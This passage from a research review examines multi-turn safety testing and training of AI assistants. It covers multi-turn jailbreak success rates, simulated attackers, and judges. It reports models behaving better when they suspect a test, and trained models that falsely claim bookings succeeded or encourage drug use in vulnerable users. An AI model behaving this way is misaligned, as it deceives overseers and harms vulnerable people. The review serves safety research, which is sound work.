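Outside researchers can also run tests with simulated users. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, has one model hold conversations with the model being tested and another grade the transcripts. Zhang and colleagues' system, CogSafe, is also public. It picks a type of harm, invents a realistic situation and chooses persuasion strategies from a collection of 258. After each safe reply, it works out why the model didn't give in, looks for a weakness and writes the next message. In one example, the model refuses to explain how to get into someone's email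 account, so the simulated user asks how a consultant in a story might find a flaw in an email system.

Persuasion strategies and the malicious goals in HarmAmp suit a simulated attacker. In tests for delusion, crisis or companionship, the simulated user needs a vulnerability and a reason to keep talking. A tester could pair several vulnerabilities with several reasons and run many conversations for each pair to find which kinds of user a model serves badly.

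### Cisco's comparison of 15 models

The largest differences between single-turn and multi-turn results come from Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco study, tested 15 commercial models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against seven of the models.

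| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 | 73 | +55 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34 | 88 | +54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 25 | +22 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24 | 43 | +19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 11 | +9 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34 | 8 | −26 |
| Nova Lite | 64 | 29 | −35 |

Conley and Chang conclude that single-turn results are a poor guide to multi-turn safety, and the table supports this. Nova 2 Lite and Grok without reasoning were equally vulnerable to single prompts, but Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models and Grok without reasoning had the highest. Turning on reasoning halved Grok's multi-turn rate, which matters to customers who choose the setting.

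However, the study does not isolate the effect of extra turns. An attacker with several turns can always start with the best single prompt, so extra turns cannot make the best available attack weaker. The drop for the Nova models must come from differences between the attacks or in how Cisco counted them. Single prompts used tactics such as impersonating another AI, while multi-turn attacks used strategies such as role play and gradual escalation. Differences in the attacks or the counting could also explain part of the rise for Gemini and Grok.

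The margins of error are probably too narrow as well. The multi-turn attacks came from 1,456 conversations, or about 97 per model, with nearly five attacks in each. Conley and Chang treated all attacks as independent, which gives a margin of about ±4 points for GPT-5.4. If attacks in the same conversation always succeeded or failed together, the margin would be about ±9. Wider margins would not change the conclusion for the largest shifts, but the true order of the seven models with multi-turn rates between 11% and 17% could be different.

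Cisco chose difficult attacks and tested the models without the instructions and filters that products usually add. Its commercial interest is a reason to want a replication, though Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that assessed chatbots for teenagers' mental health, also concluded that strong single-turn performance "masks multi-turn failures". Conley and Chang took the success labels from an existing dataset and did not recheck them.

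### Simulated users who don't behave like people

A conversation can't distort a simulated user's beliefs or lead it to neglect its friends, because it has neither. If it writes "I'm convinced now", those words reflect its instructions and its underlying model's prediction of what such a person would write. A test with simulated users can therefore show that an assistant flatters a user who seems vulnerable, but not how many vulnerable people the flattery would harm.

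Simulated users can also react differently from real people over time. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people gradually tired of the warmer models, but a simulated user told to be lonely and devoted may stay devoted indefinitely. CogSafe's simulated user keeps looking for weaknesses after every refusal, whereas many real people would give up. This persistence overstates the risk from ordinary users, but a five-turn conversation may understate the risk to someone like Allan Brooks, who talked to ChatGPT for over 300 hours.

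One way to check realism is to see whether a judge can tell simulated material from real material. OpenAI did this for coding agents, whose simulations have to imitate the agents' tools. A model compared simulated runs with the originals and picked the simulated one as real 42% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The same check on simulated users would catch unnatural wording, but it could miss a simulated user who writes convincing messages and is still much easier to persuade than a person.

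A stricter check would be to test whether simulated users reproduce a result already known from people. For example, researchers could have simulated users talk to the warm and cold models from the trial by Kirk and colleagues. If the simulated users' liking for the warm models stayed the same over twenty sessions, the simulator would be missing a reaction that people have. Passing would give researchers some reason to trust the simulator with similar models, but less reason to trust it with very different ones.

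Human studies avoid this problem but cannot keep up with releases. OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card on 9 July 2026 and the GPT-6 Astra card eight weeks later, on 3 September. A four-week randomised trial that began on the day of the first release would have left four weeks for analysis before a more capable model was released. Human studies are therefore more useful for learning which behaviours harm people and for checking simulators than for approving each new model.

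### Judges that miss patterns

A judge can seem to detect failures that don't show in the material it is given. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, took correct runs of an AI agent at a simulated support desk and inserted one fault into each. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged, as could happen if the agent skipped a check but sent the customer the same message. A judge given only the request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the type.

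The judge was reading exactly the same text as in the correct runs, so it must have flagged those just as often, and this result is not even a partial success. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the flag rate on the matching correct runs from the recall. For faults that spoiled the outcome, recall was 84% and the difference was 39 points. For faults that didn't, recall was 45% and the difference was 5 points. When the same model was told to check every step, it flagged every fault of the four hidden types and none of 100 correct runs.

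Judges of long conversations need the same kind of test, with each harmful transcript paired with a copy edited to remove the harm. The deletion test is one way to produce such pairs. Mohammadi's remedy may work less well on long conversations, because each inserted fault was in a single step. A judge that checks every turn separately would still miss the user who reveals her identity piece by piece.

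Two unrelated papers from August 2026 are both called *TRACE*, and both are somewhat relevant to judges. One is a benchmark that tests guard models on the prompts, written reasoning and final responses of reasoning models. The 18 guard models it tested were much less reliable on the reasoning than on the prompts or responses, and they had trouble extracting the evidence for their verdicts. Judges of long chats may have similar trouble finding the few passages that matter, although a model's reasoning differs from a conversation with a user.

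*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence against multi-turn jailbreaks. Before each reply, the model reads the conversation so far and looks for 11 signs of manipulation, such as gradual escalation or a false claim of authority. It considers an innocent and a malicious reading of the user's intent and rates the plausibility of each from 1 to 10. It then gives a risk score and decides whether to answer, answer cautiously or refuse.

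In attacks, the model found at least one sign of manipulation in 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns. In harmless conversations, the rate stayed near zero. We would expect this pattern if the evidence builds up gradually and the model can recognise it. But some attacks stop once they succeed, so conversations in which the defence failed early are less likely to reach turn 7.

Across seven attack methods, the new defence reduced the average attack success rate from 74.9% to 14.5%. STAIR, the next best defence, reduced it to 31.4%. Most of this lead came from methods that Miah and colleagues had used to create training data. On the other two methods, attacks succeeded 20.0% and 19.2% of the time against the new defence, compared with 24.2% and 20.0% against STAIR. Those are differences of five requests and one request out of 120. The new defence had a clearer advantage on harmless but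 sensitive requests, fully answering 93% of them, compared with 53% for STAIR.

The results show that a model can learn to recognise a pattern over several turns when given the signs to look for, but not that it would recognise delusion or dependence. The man with the gravity theory isn't trying to manipulate the assistant, so a judge for his conversation would need different signs, such as praise that grows without new evidence.

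### Models that recognise a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would with a real user. OpenAI had models continue recorded coding tasks from its own staff, then checked their written reasoning for this suspicion. It appeared in 8.83% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, 4.76% of GPT-6 Sol's and 2.56% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 0.75% in the original work, which several models had produced. So the tests did not look entirely real even though they started from real records, perhaps because OpenAI had to simulate the tools. Chats without tools might give models fewer clues that they are being tested.

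Even a little suspicion of being tested could distort a comparison of rare failures. In 50,319 tasks, GPT-6 Sol had 42 serious failures and GPT-5.6 Sol had 66. GPT-6 Sol showed suspicion in about 2,400 tasks. If it behaved well in 1% of these only because it suspected a test, its true count would also be 66.

OpenAI checked for this by excluding every task in which any of the three models showed suspicion. GPT-6 Sol still had 37% fewer serious failures, about the same advantage as before. This is reassuring about suspicion that the models write down, but it is weaker evidence about suspicion that they leave out of their reasoning, and newer models have more control over what they write there. When OpenAI told models to reason in a particular way, such as alternating capital and small letters, GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of cases with medium-length reasoning, compared with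 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

For wellbeing tests, a tester could give a model the same request in an obviously artificial conversation and in a natural one. If the model is much safer in the artificial one, its test scores probably overstate its safety.

### Scoring a whole conversation

The simplest way to combine a judge's grades for every reply is to average them, but an average can hide a grave failure. If an assistant gives 49 safe replies and then explains a method of suicide, 98% of its replies are still safe.

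OpenAI's simulated-user tests average over replies, so GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 85.6% on self-harm means that 14.4% of its replies were unsafe. We can't tell from the score how many conversations contained an unsafe reply. If each conversation had ten replies, the unsafe ones could all come from 14.4% of the conversations, or every conversation could contain at least one.

Scoring each conversation by its worst turn solves this problem, because one grave failure is enough to fail the conversation. But it misses harm that accumulates. If a judge rates flattery from 0 to 10, a conversation with one compliment rated 3 gets the same score as a conversation with forty such compliments. A worst-turn score also ignores recovery. An assistant that calls a theory a breakthrough and corrects itself in the next turn scores no better than one that never corrects itself.

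Judging errors also matter more with this kind of scoring. For multi-turn jailbreaks, OpenAI counts a model as successful only if it resists every attack in a given number of attempts. The judge's false alarms therefore add up over attempts, just as a per-turn classifier's false alarms add up over turns. OpenAI notes that with many attempts, both the model and the grader have to be robust.

A survival curve also shows when conversations fail. Medical researchers use such curves to show what share of patients are still alive after each year of a study. Here, the curve shows what share of conversations are still free of failure after each turn. If hₜ is the share of conversations safe until turn t that fail in that turn, the curve is

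S(t) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₜ).

Conversations that end early need some care. In the invented example below, 100 conversations begin, and after each turn some users leave conversations that have had no failure.

| Turn | Conversations still running and safe at the start | First failures in this turn | Users who then leave | Share still safe, S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 8 | 98% |
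| 2 | 90 | 9 | 21 | 88% |
| 3 | 60 | 6 | 14 | 79% |
| 4 | 40 | 2 | 18 | 75% |
| 5 | 20 | 2 | 18 | 68% |

In turn 2, for example, 9 of the 90 remaining conversations fail, so the share still safe is 98% × 90%, or 88%. The 310 replies include 21 failures, so 93% of replies are safe, and 79 of the 100 conversations never fail. Both figures are higher than the curve's final value of 68% because many users left before a later reply could fail. That final value is also the least certain, since one more failure in turn 5 would reduce it to 64%.

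The calculation assumes that users who leave would have faced the same later risk as those who stay. This could easily be wrong for dependence. If people who are becoming dependent stay longest, the later rows cover a more vulnerable group than the one that started, and the curve overstates the risk to a typical user. Testers can avoid this problem with simulated users by running every conversation to the same length.

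Zhang and colleagues count every turn after the first unsafe reply as unsafe, so their results are effectively survival curves. Without an added system prompt, 85% of conversations with Qwen2.5-plus and 84% with ChatGPT-4o were still safe after one turn. After five turns, the figures were 35% and 54%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much safer throughout, at 92% after five turns, but about 4% of its conversations that were still safe after four turns became unsafe in the fifth, compared with less than 2% in each earlier turn. These models are old, but the results show that a short test can miss a risk that rises in later turns.

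A survival curve can also cover failures that no single reply contains, if the judge checks the whole conversation after each turn, not just the newest reply. For the woman who reveals her identity piece by piece, the failure comes in the turn when the third fact makes her identifiable. A survival curve works for safety properties because later turns cannot undo a violation. But beliefs can change back, so for the man with the gravity theory a tester would also need to record how many conversations return to a sensible view and how long that takes.

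## Training on whole conversations

If tests show that a model tends to inflate its users' theories, the developer can try to train the tendency away, but the usual training method may have helped cause it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people or models compare possible replies to the same message without checking how the conversation turns out. The assistant then learns to write replies that score highly with a preference model trained on those comparisons. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for models optimised for well-being, argues that such comparisons give too much weight to quick emotional relief and smooth conversation.

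### Three well-rated replies and a bad conversation

In the gravity theory example, the assistant can flatter the user or help him in each of three turns. He rates each reply out of 10 as soon as he gets it.

| What he does | Flattering reply | Rating | Useful reply | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the idea | Calls it promising | 8 | Asks what it predicts | 7 |
| Expands it | Calls it original | 9 | Mentions a measurement that contradicts it | 5 |
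| Wants to write to an institute | Drafts the letter | 9 | Suggests asking a physics teacher first | 6 |

Suppose people who know what happened afterwards would score the conversation at 10 points, minus 3 for each flattering reply. Always choosing the better-rated reply then produces the worst of the eight possible conversations, with a score of 1, while always choosing the worse-rated reply produces the best, with a score of 10.

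Adding up his ratings over the whole conversation doesn't help, because the flattering replies earn 26 points and the useful ones 18. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes an assistant that learns to maximise a simulated user's average rating across turns. With this user, that assistant would learn to flatter. Including more turns in training isn't enough without better evidence of how the conversation went.

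Training only on first replies would also leave out most of the behaviour that needs correcting. *FIGS* (2026) tested sycophancy over five turns and had a judge quote the sentence that showed each failure most clearly. Only 6% of these sentences came from the first reply, compared with the 20% expected from an even spread, and 57% came from the last two. The judge picked the clearest failure, not the earliest, so milder flattery may have started sooner.

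### What users and a preference model reward

Sharma and colleagues checked whether real users rate harmful conversations more highly. They classified more than 500,000 interactions that Claude users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation. The pattern was similar across subject areas.

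Approval was also above average when users had apparently come to believe something false, but well below average when they had made a value judgement or taken an action that didn't fit their own values. Perhaps users give low ratings only when they notice the harm. But the researchers often identified these judgements and actions by the user's regret, so the low ratings partly result from the method.

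The ratings come from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful assistant. A woman might give a thumbs up for comfort after a break-up despite the assistant's harsh verdict on her partner. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but the study couldn't establish whether the models, the users or their rating habits had changed.

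The researchers also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations whose last message invited a disempowering reply, for example by asking the assistant what to do. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered each one ten times under instructions that encouraged such replies. The researchers kept the 360 conversations that produced the most disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each of these, and Opus 4.5 labelled the replies.

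The test used best-of-N sampling, which generates N replies and keeps the one the preference model scores highest. A larger N selects more strongly for whatever the preference model rewards. Suppose half of all replies are disempowering. If the preference model always scored those replies below the others, best-of-N would select one only when all N were disempowering, which happens once in 256 times if N is 8. If the scores were unrelated to disempowerment, it would select one half the time, however large N was. The tested preference model was close to the second case, since the rate of disempowering replies changed little as N increased to 32.

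This result is better than the thumbs data would suggest, but training against this preference model still offers little protection. The conversations were artificial, and Opus sometimes gave different labels to replies that looked the same. This noise could have hidden a weak preference in either direction. The preference model also chose only the next reply, so the test didn't measure what it would favour over forty turns.

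### One score for the whole transcript

The obvious alternative is to score the finished conversation. A common algorithm for this, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the assistant hold several conversations from the same starting point and compares their scores. Conversation i gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores.

Training makes every reply in a conversation more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. *SEAD* (2026), which trains customer-service agents, leaves out the division.

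Suppose four conversations about the gravity theory have zero, one, two and three flattering replies, and score 10, 7, 4 and 1. Their advantages are about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The second conversation is above average, so training reinforces all three of its replies, including the flattering one. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) describes the same problem with an assistant that asks one useful question and one redundant one, and gets the same credit for both. Over many groups the mistakes tend to cancel out, because flattering replies turn up more often in low-scoring conversations, but this takes more examples when conversations are longer.

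Rare harms are even harder to train against, because if every conversation in a group has the same score, all the advantages are zero and the assistant learns nothing from that group. With a harm that affects 1 in 1,300 conversations, only about 0.3% of groups of four would contain a case. Developers would therefore have to start from situations where the harm is likely.

One way to assign credit more precisely is to train a critic, a model that predicts the final score from the conversation so far. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, gives the standard update:

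V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α[rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)].

Here V(sₜ) is the prediction at turn t, rₜ is any reward received in that turn, α is the learning rate, and γ sets how much later rewards count. If the predicted score falls from 8 to 5 after the assistant calls the theory original, training attributes the drop to that reply. The critic also uses the drop to correct its earlier prediction, lowering it from 8 to 7.7 when α = 0.1, γ = 1 and rₜ = 0.

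*MICA* (2026), a method for emotional-support conversations, combines each reply's immediate reward with the total reward from that turn onwards. It avoids using a critic, whose errors can accumulate over many turns. It also avoids comparing several replies at every turn, which isn't practical because four alternatives at each of ten turns would produce over a million conversations.

A person or an automated judge still has to produce the score, and automated judges are least reliable on long material. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), which tested judges on records of AI agents at work, accuracy dropped sharply above 32,000 tokens, and several judges did worse than chance. *MemoryRewardBench* (2026) also found that accuracy fell with length, and that some verdicts changed when the two candidates swapped places. Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT was over a million words long, far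 more than 32,000 tokens.

A score for the whole conversation can also reward the wrong thing. *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) tracks "End Risk", the risk that the user will end the chat. In its sample conversation, End Risk rises to 1.0 with ordinary GRPO but falls from 0.22 to 0.17 with the new method. The paper presents this fall as sustained engagement, but an assistant that gets better at keeping users in the chat is worse for a user who is becoming dependent on it.

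### Simulating the next few turns

A developer can also score each reply by what it is likely to lead to. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, have a simulated user continue the conversation after each candidate reply, then calculate

MR(mⱼ) = E[R*(conversation up to and including reply mⱼ, plus simulated future turns)].

R* combines success at the user's task with a judge's score for interactivity and subtracts a penalty for length. In one example, a user asks for code to split a text file into words. One reply makes several unwarranted assumptions and gives faulty code, while another asks what the user wants. Neither solves the task immediately, so both score zero on task success. Two simulated turns later, asking the question has led to a correct program.

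The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with several versions of this method. In one version, the model learns from pairs of better and worse replies as it generates new conversations. The table compares that trained model with the same base model given only an instruction to ask questions.

| Measure | Instructed | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target document (BLEU) | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code that passes its tests | 11.0% | 13.0% |
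| Correct maths answers | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity when editing documents, out of 100 | 62 | 92 |

Task performance improved only slightly in absolute terms. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents over at least eight turns, satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the base model, and people took 10.4% less time. One complaint about the base model was that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". In a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but correctly gave a direct answer to only 72% of clear ones, down from 90%.

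Wu and colleagues looked no more than three turns ahead and recommended two as a compromise between looking further and using less compute. Two or three turns are enough for a clarifying question to prove useful, but too few for a delusion to develop.

The result also depends on the simulated user. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a simulated patient with depression may become cheerful after a single turn. Training with that patient would teach an assistant that one kind sentence is enough to cure depression. The paper therefore trains simulated users to stay in character. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) also fine-tunes the simulated user first, then trains the assistant on conversations of up to seven rounds, rewarding it only at the end of each one.

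### Ratings given after the consequences

People can judge advice better once they know its results. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, distinguish a user's expectations after a conversation from what is likely to happen. In simplified form,

foresight value = Σₛ b(s)u(s), and hindsight value = Σₛ p(s)u(s).

Here u(s) is how well the user does in situation s, b(s) is the probability the user gives s after talking to the assistant, and p(s) is the probability of s according to a separate model of the world. Suppose a television is worth 1 to a customer if it has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't. If the assistant convinces him there is a 90% chance that it does, the foresight value is 0.8. If the true probability is 10%, the hindsight value is −0.8. Immediate ratings reward the assistant for raising b(s), which it can do by lying. Lying can't raise p(s) if the world model's input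 excludes the sales talk.

The researchers trained shopping assistants on judgements by a language model that played the customer. One kind learned from judgements made straight after the conversation, and the other from judgements made after a simulation showed whether the purchase met the customer's needs. The researchers then tested both kinds with 200 people.

| Measure | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on hindsight judgements |
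|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Utility was 0 if the person bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked a required feature. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. People's immediate satisfaction was nearly the same with both assistants, although one left people much worse off. This is the section's clearest evidence that the timing of a rating matters.

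But it is much harder to simulate whether a woman who talks to an assistant instead of her sister will be lonelier in a year than to check whether a television has 8K resolution. Real users' ratings can also stay wrong after the consequences arrive. In the Claude study, most users who had acted on false beliefs still held them, so they might still be grateful for the conversation. Hindsight training also improved the score on a general test of sycophancy only slightly, from 0.685 for the original model to 0.667, where lower is better.

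### Choosing between finished conversations

Comparing two finished conversations may be easier than scoring either one. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, point out that raters can't easily tell whether a direct answer is better than a clarifying question until they see how the user responds. Their method, MTPO, therefore uses preferences between whole conversations and looks for

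π* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

where π is a way of behaving and P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a judge prefers a conversation produced by π to one produced by π′. The solution, a Nash equilibrium, is a way of behaving that no alternative beats more than half the time. It exists even when preferences go in circles, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, which no set of numerical scores can represent.

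To improve individual replies, the algorithm estimates the probability that a conversation containing a given reply will be preferred to another, and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model. In simulated lessons between a teacher and a student, it beat methods that compared single turns and one that first turned preferences between whole conversations into scores. A language model supplied the preferences, using a written description of effective learning, so the experiment doesn't show that real students would learn more.

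Lang and colleagues also trained a simulated car dealer to get the highest price from a customer. MTPO did about as well as training directly on the price. The same algorithm can thus train a model to teach a student or to get more money from a customer, depending on which conversations the judge prefers.

### A limit on total harm

Instead of combining harm and usefulness in one score, a developer can set a limit on harm. Let R(τ) be the usefulness of conversation τ, C(τ) the total harm over all its turns, and d the limit. The problem is to

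maximise E[R(τ)] subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ d.

The standard solution uses the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = E[R(τ)] − λ(E[C(τ)] − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The assistant learns to maximise L while the training program adjusts λ, the weight given to harm. After each batch, the program sets λ to max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d)), where Ĉ is the average harm in the batch, d is the limit on harm and η is a step size. The weight rises when average harm is above the limit and falls when it is below. TrajSafe's training instead gives harm a fixed weight.

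Suppose a warm style has usefulness 10 and harm 4, a careful style has usefulness 7 and harm 1, and the limit on average harm is 2. At λ = 1 the two styles are equally good. Using the warm style in a third of conversations and the careful style in the rest gives average harm of 2 and average usefulness of 8, which is the highest usefulness any mixture of the two can reach within the limit.

Because C adds up harm over the conversation, this approach suits running totals such as gambling deposits. But the limit applies to the average across conversations, so an assistant could meet it while causing harm of 100 in 2% of conversations and none in the others. A limit on the share of conversations with serious harm, P(C(τ) > c) ≤ δ, prevents this if the developer also checks it separately for vulnerable users. Neither limit helps with harms that the judge can't recognise.

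### Training against sycophancy and drift

Such training should include conversations on the subjects that make models drift furthest from their usual assistant character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured this drift in models' internal activity, using 100 simulated conversations of up to 15 turns for each subject. Models drifted only slightly when the subject was coding or writing. They drifted much further in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI self-awareness, even though nobody was trying to jailbreak them. Long coding sessions would therefore give a developer few examples of drift to correct.

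Training against sycophancy can damage a model in other ways. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) splits the reward into separate parts and trains with GRPO. In the first version, the reward rose briefly and then collapsed as replies became uselessly short. Setting a minimum reply length stabilized training, and a third version had the highest and steadiest rewards.

*TD-DPO* (2026), a study of dialogues about autism therapy, found a different fault in DPO, a common method that trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Models trained with DPO became more likely to repeat themselves in loops when a user invited sycophancy. The paper traces this partly to changes in words that the two replies share, and its own method gives those words less weight. A developer who measured only agreement with the user could miss both faults, because an assistant can avoid flattering the user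 by saying almost nothing.

### A reason to change the user

A more basic problem with rewarding an assistant for the user's later state is that it can earn the reward either by serving the user well or by changing her so that she is easier to please. *EIBench* (2026) already trains assistants to manage emotions, and rewards each reply according to how it changes a simulated user's emotions and relationship state. An assistant could earn that reward by solving the user's problem, but it might also earn it by becoming the only one she confides in.

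*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem mathematically. In its model, the user's mental state θ can change, and it determines how he rates what the assistant does. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and he rates the first one −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one +100. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so an assistant that maximises the total of the ratings he gives at each step will convert him, even though the original Bob would want it never to start.

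A short horizon removes this incentive but can create others. In another of their examples, clickbait pleases a user at first but later makes him distrust all recommendations, so a system avoids clickbait only if it looks more than one step ahead. Kirk and colleagues found that early ratings overstate people's later approval of warm models, which suggests that a longer horizon could also discourage some excess warmth. A longer horizon helps when the harm eventually lowers the ratings, but makes things worse when the harm raises them.

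Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives, which differ mainly in whose values count. Five of them show the difficulty.

| Whose values count | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | Rewards changing him into someone easier to please |
| The user's at the end | Ignores every objection he had before he changed |
| The user's at the start | Can prevent him from changing his mind |
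| Those he would have developed without the assistant | Gives no credit for helping him improve on them |
| A chosen set of values | Somebody has to choose them |

Ratings that users give once they know the consequences come close to the second objective. Such ratings work for televisions because buying a television doesn't change what the customer wants from it.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed the effects of this incentive in simulations. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In therapy-like chats, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who rewarded it for doing so.

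In the most worrying test, only 2% of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from hints in their background, such as being easily convinced, and encouraged harm only when talking to them. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't change.

Two remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, even as 75% of the training set, improved the test scores but hardly reduced harm in therapy-like chats. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about success and instead talked users out of travelling.

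The researchers designed the simulated users to be exploitable, so these results don't show how often real training would produce such behaviour. The conversations also lasted only one or two turns. Training over ten steps was too unstable to increase the harm further, and Williams and colleagues attributed the instability to a weak training method.

That reassurance is weaker now, because multi-turn training has improved. There is also more evidence from real products now. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a noticeably sycophantic ChatGPT update, and later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs ratings had probably contributed. The thumbs data from Claude then showed that real users, too, often approve of conversations that could distort their beliefs or choices. The targeting of a small vulnerable group has still been seen only in simulations.

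### Reducing the incentive

A developer could penalise influence directly, by subtracting points according to how far the user's beliefs and wishes depart from what they would have been without the assistant. Carroll and colleagues consider a strict version that allows no departure at all. In most of their examples, the assistant can comply only by doing nothing. This version would also forbid the tutor to teach the student that heavy objects don't fall faster. As with dependence, nobody can observe how the same person would have developed without the assistant.

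It is more practical to penalise particular methods of influence, such as flattery, false claims and leaving out bad news. A judge can look for flattery in a transcript and check claims about a booking against the tool's record. However, the model in the booking experiment found a method that the filter didn't cover.

Fixed reference values remove the direct reward for changing what the user wants, but they can also lock him into the values he had when they were recorded. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist at that point, the highest-scoring policy is to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant trained to serve his original ambition would keep him writing even though it made him miserable.

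For factual questions, accuracy is a reasonable fixed standard, because few people want to hold false beliefs. For questions of value, Carroll and colleagues propose a cautious rule under which the assistant may influence a user only if every version of the user that could result would consider the outcome at least as good as having no assistant. This rule would permit a warning about a nut allergy but rule out most advice on whether to become a poet. It is too restrictive to govern everything an assistant does, but it could help a developer decide which changes in a user are safe to reward.

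Keeping some measures out of training seems the most useful protection. The developer would reward the assistant's conduct and use the user's later loneliness, beliefs and habits only to check the result. This matters because, in the safety-data experiment, training on material similar to the tests improved the scores without removing the harm. The checks also have to include enough vulnerable people. If a model targets 2% of users, a random sample of 300 will contain only about six of them.

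A measure can influence a model even if it never appears in the reward. A developer who trains 32 versions and releases the one with the best loneliness score is using a form of best-of-32 sampling, and that score will overstate how well the released version does. Testing it on a new group of users, whose results play no part in choosing the model, would give a fairer estimate.
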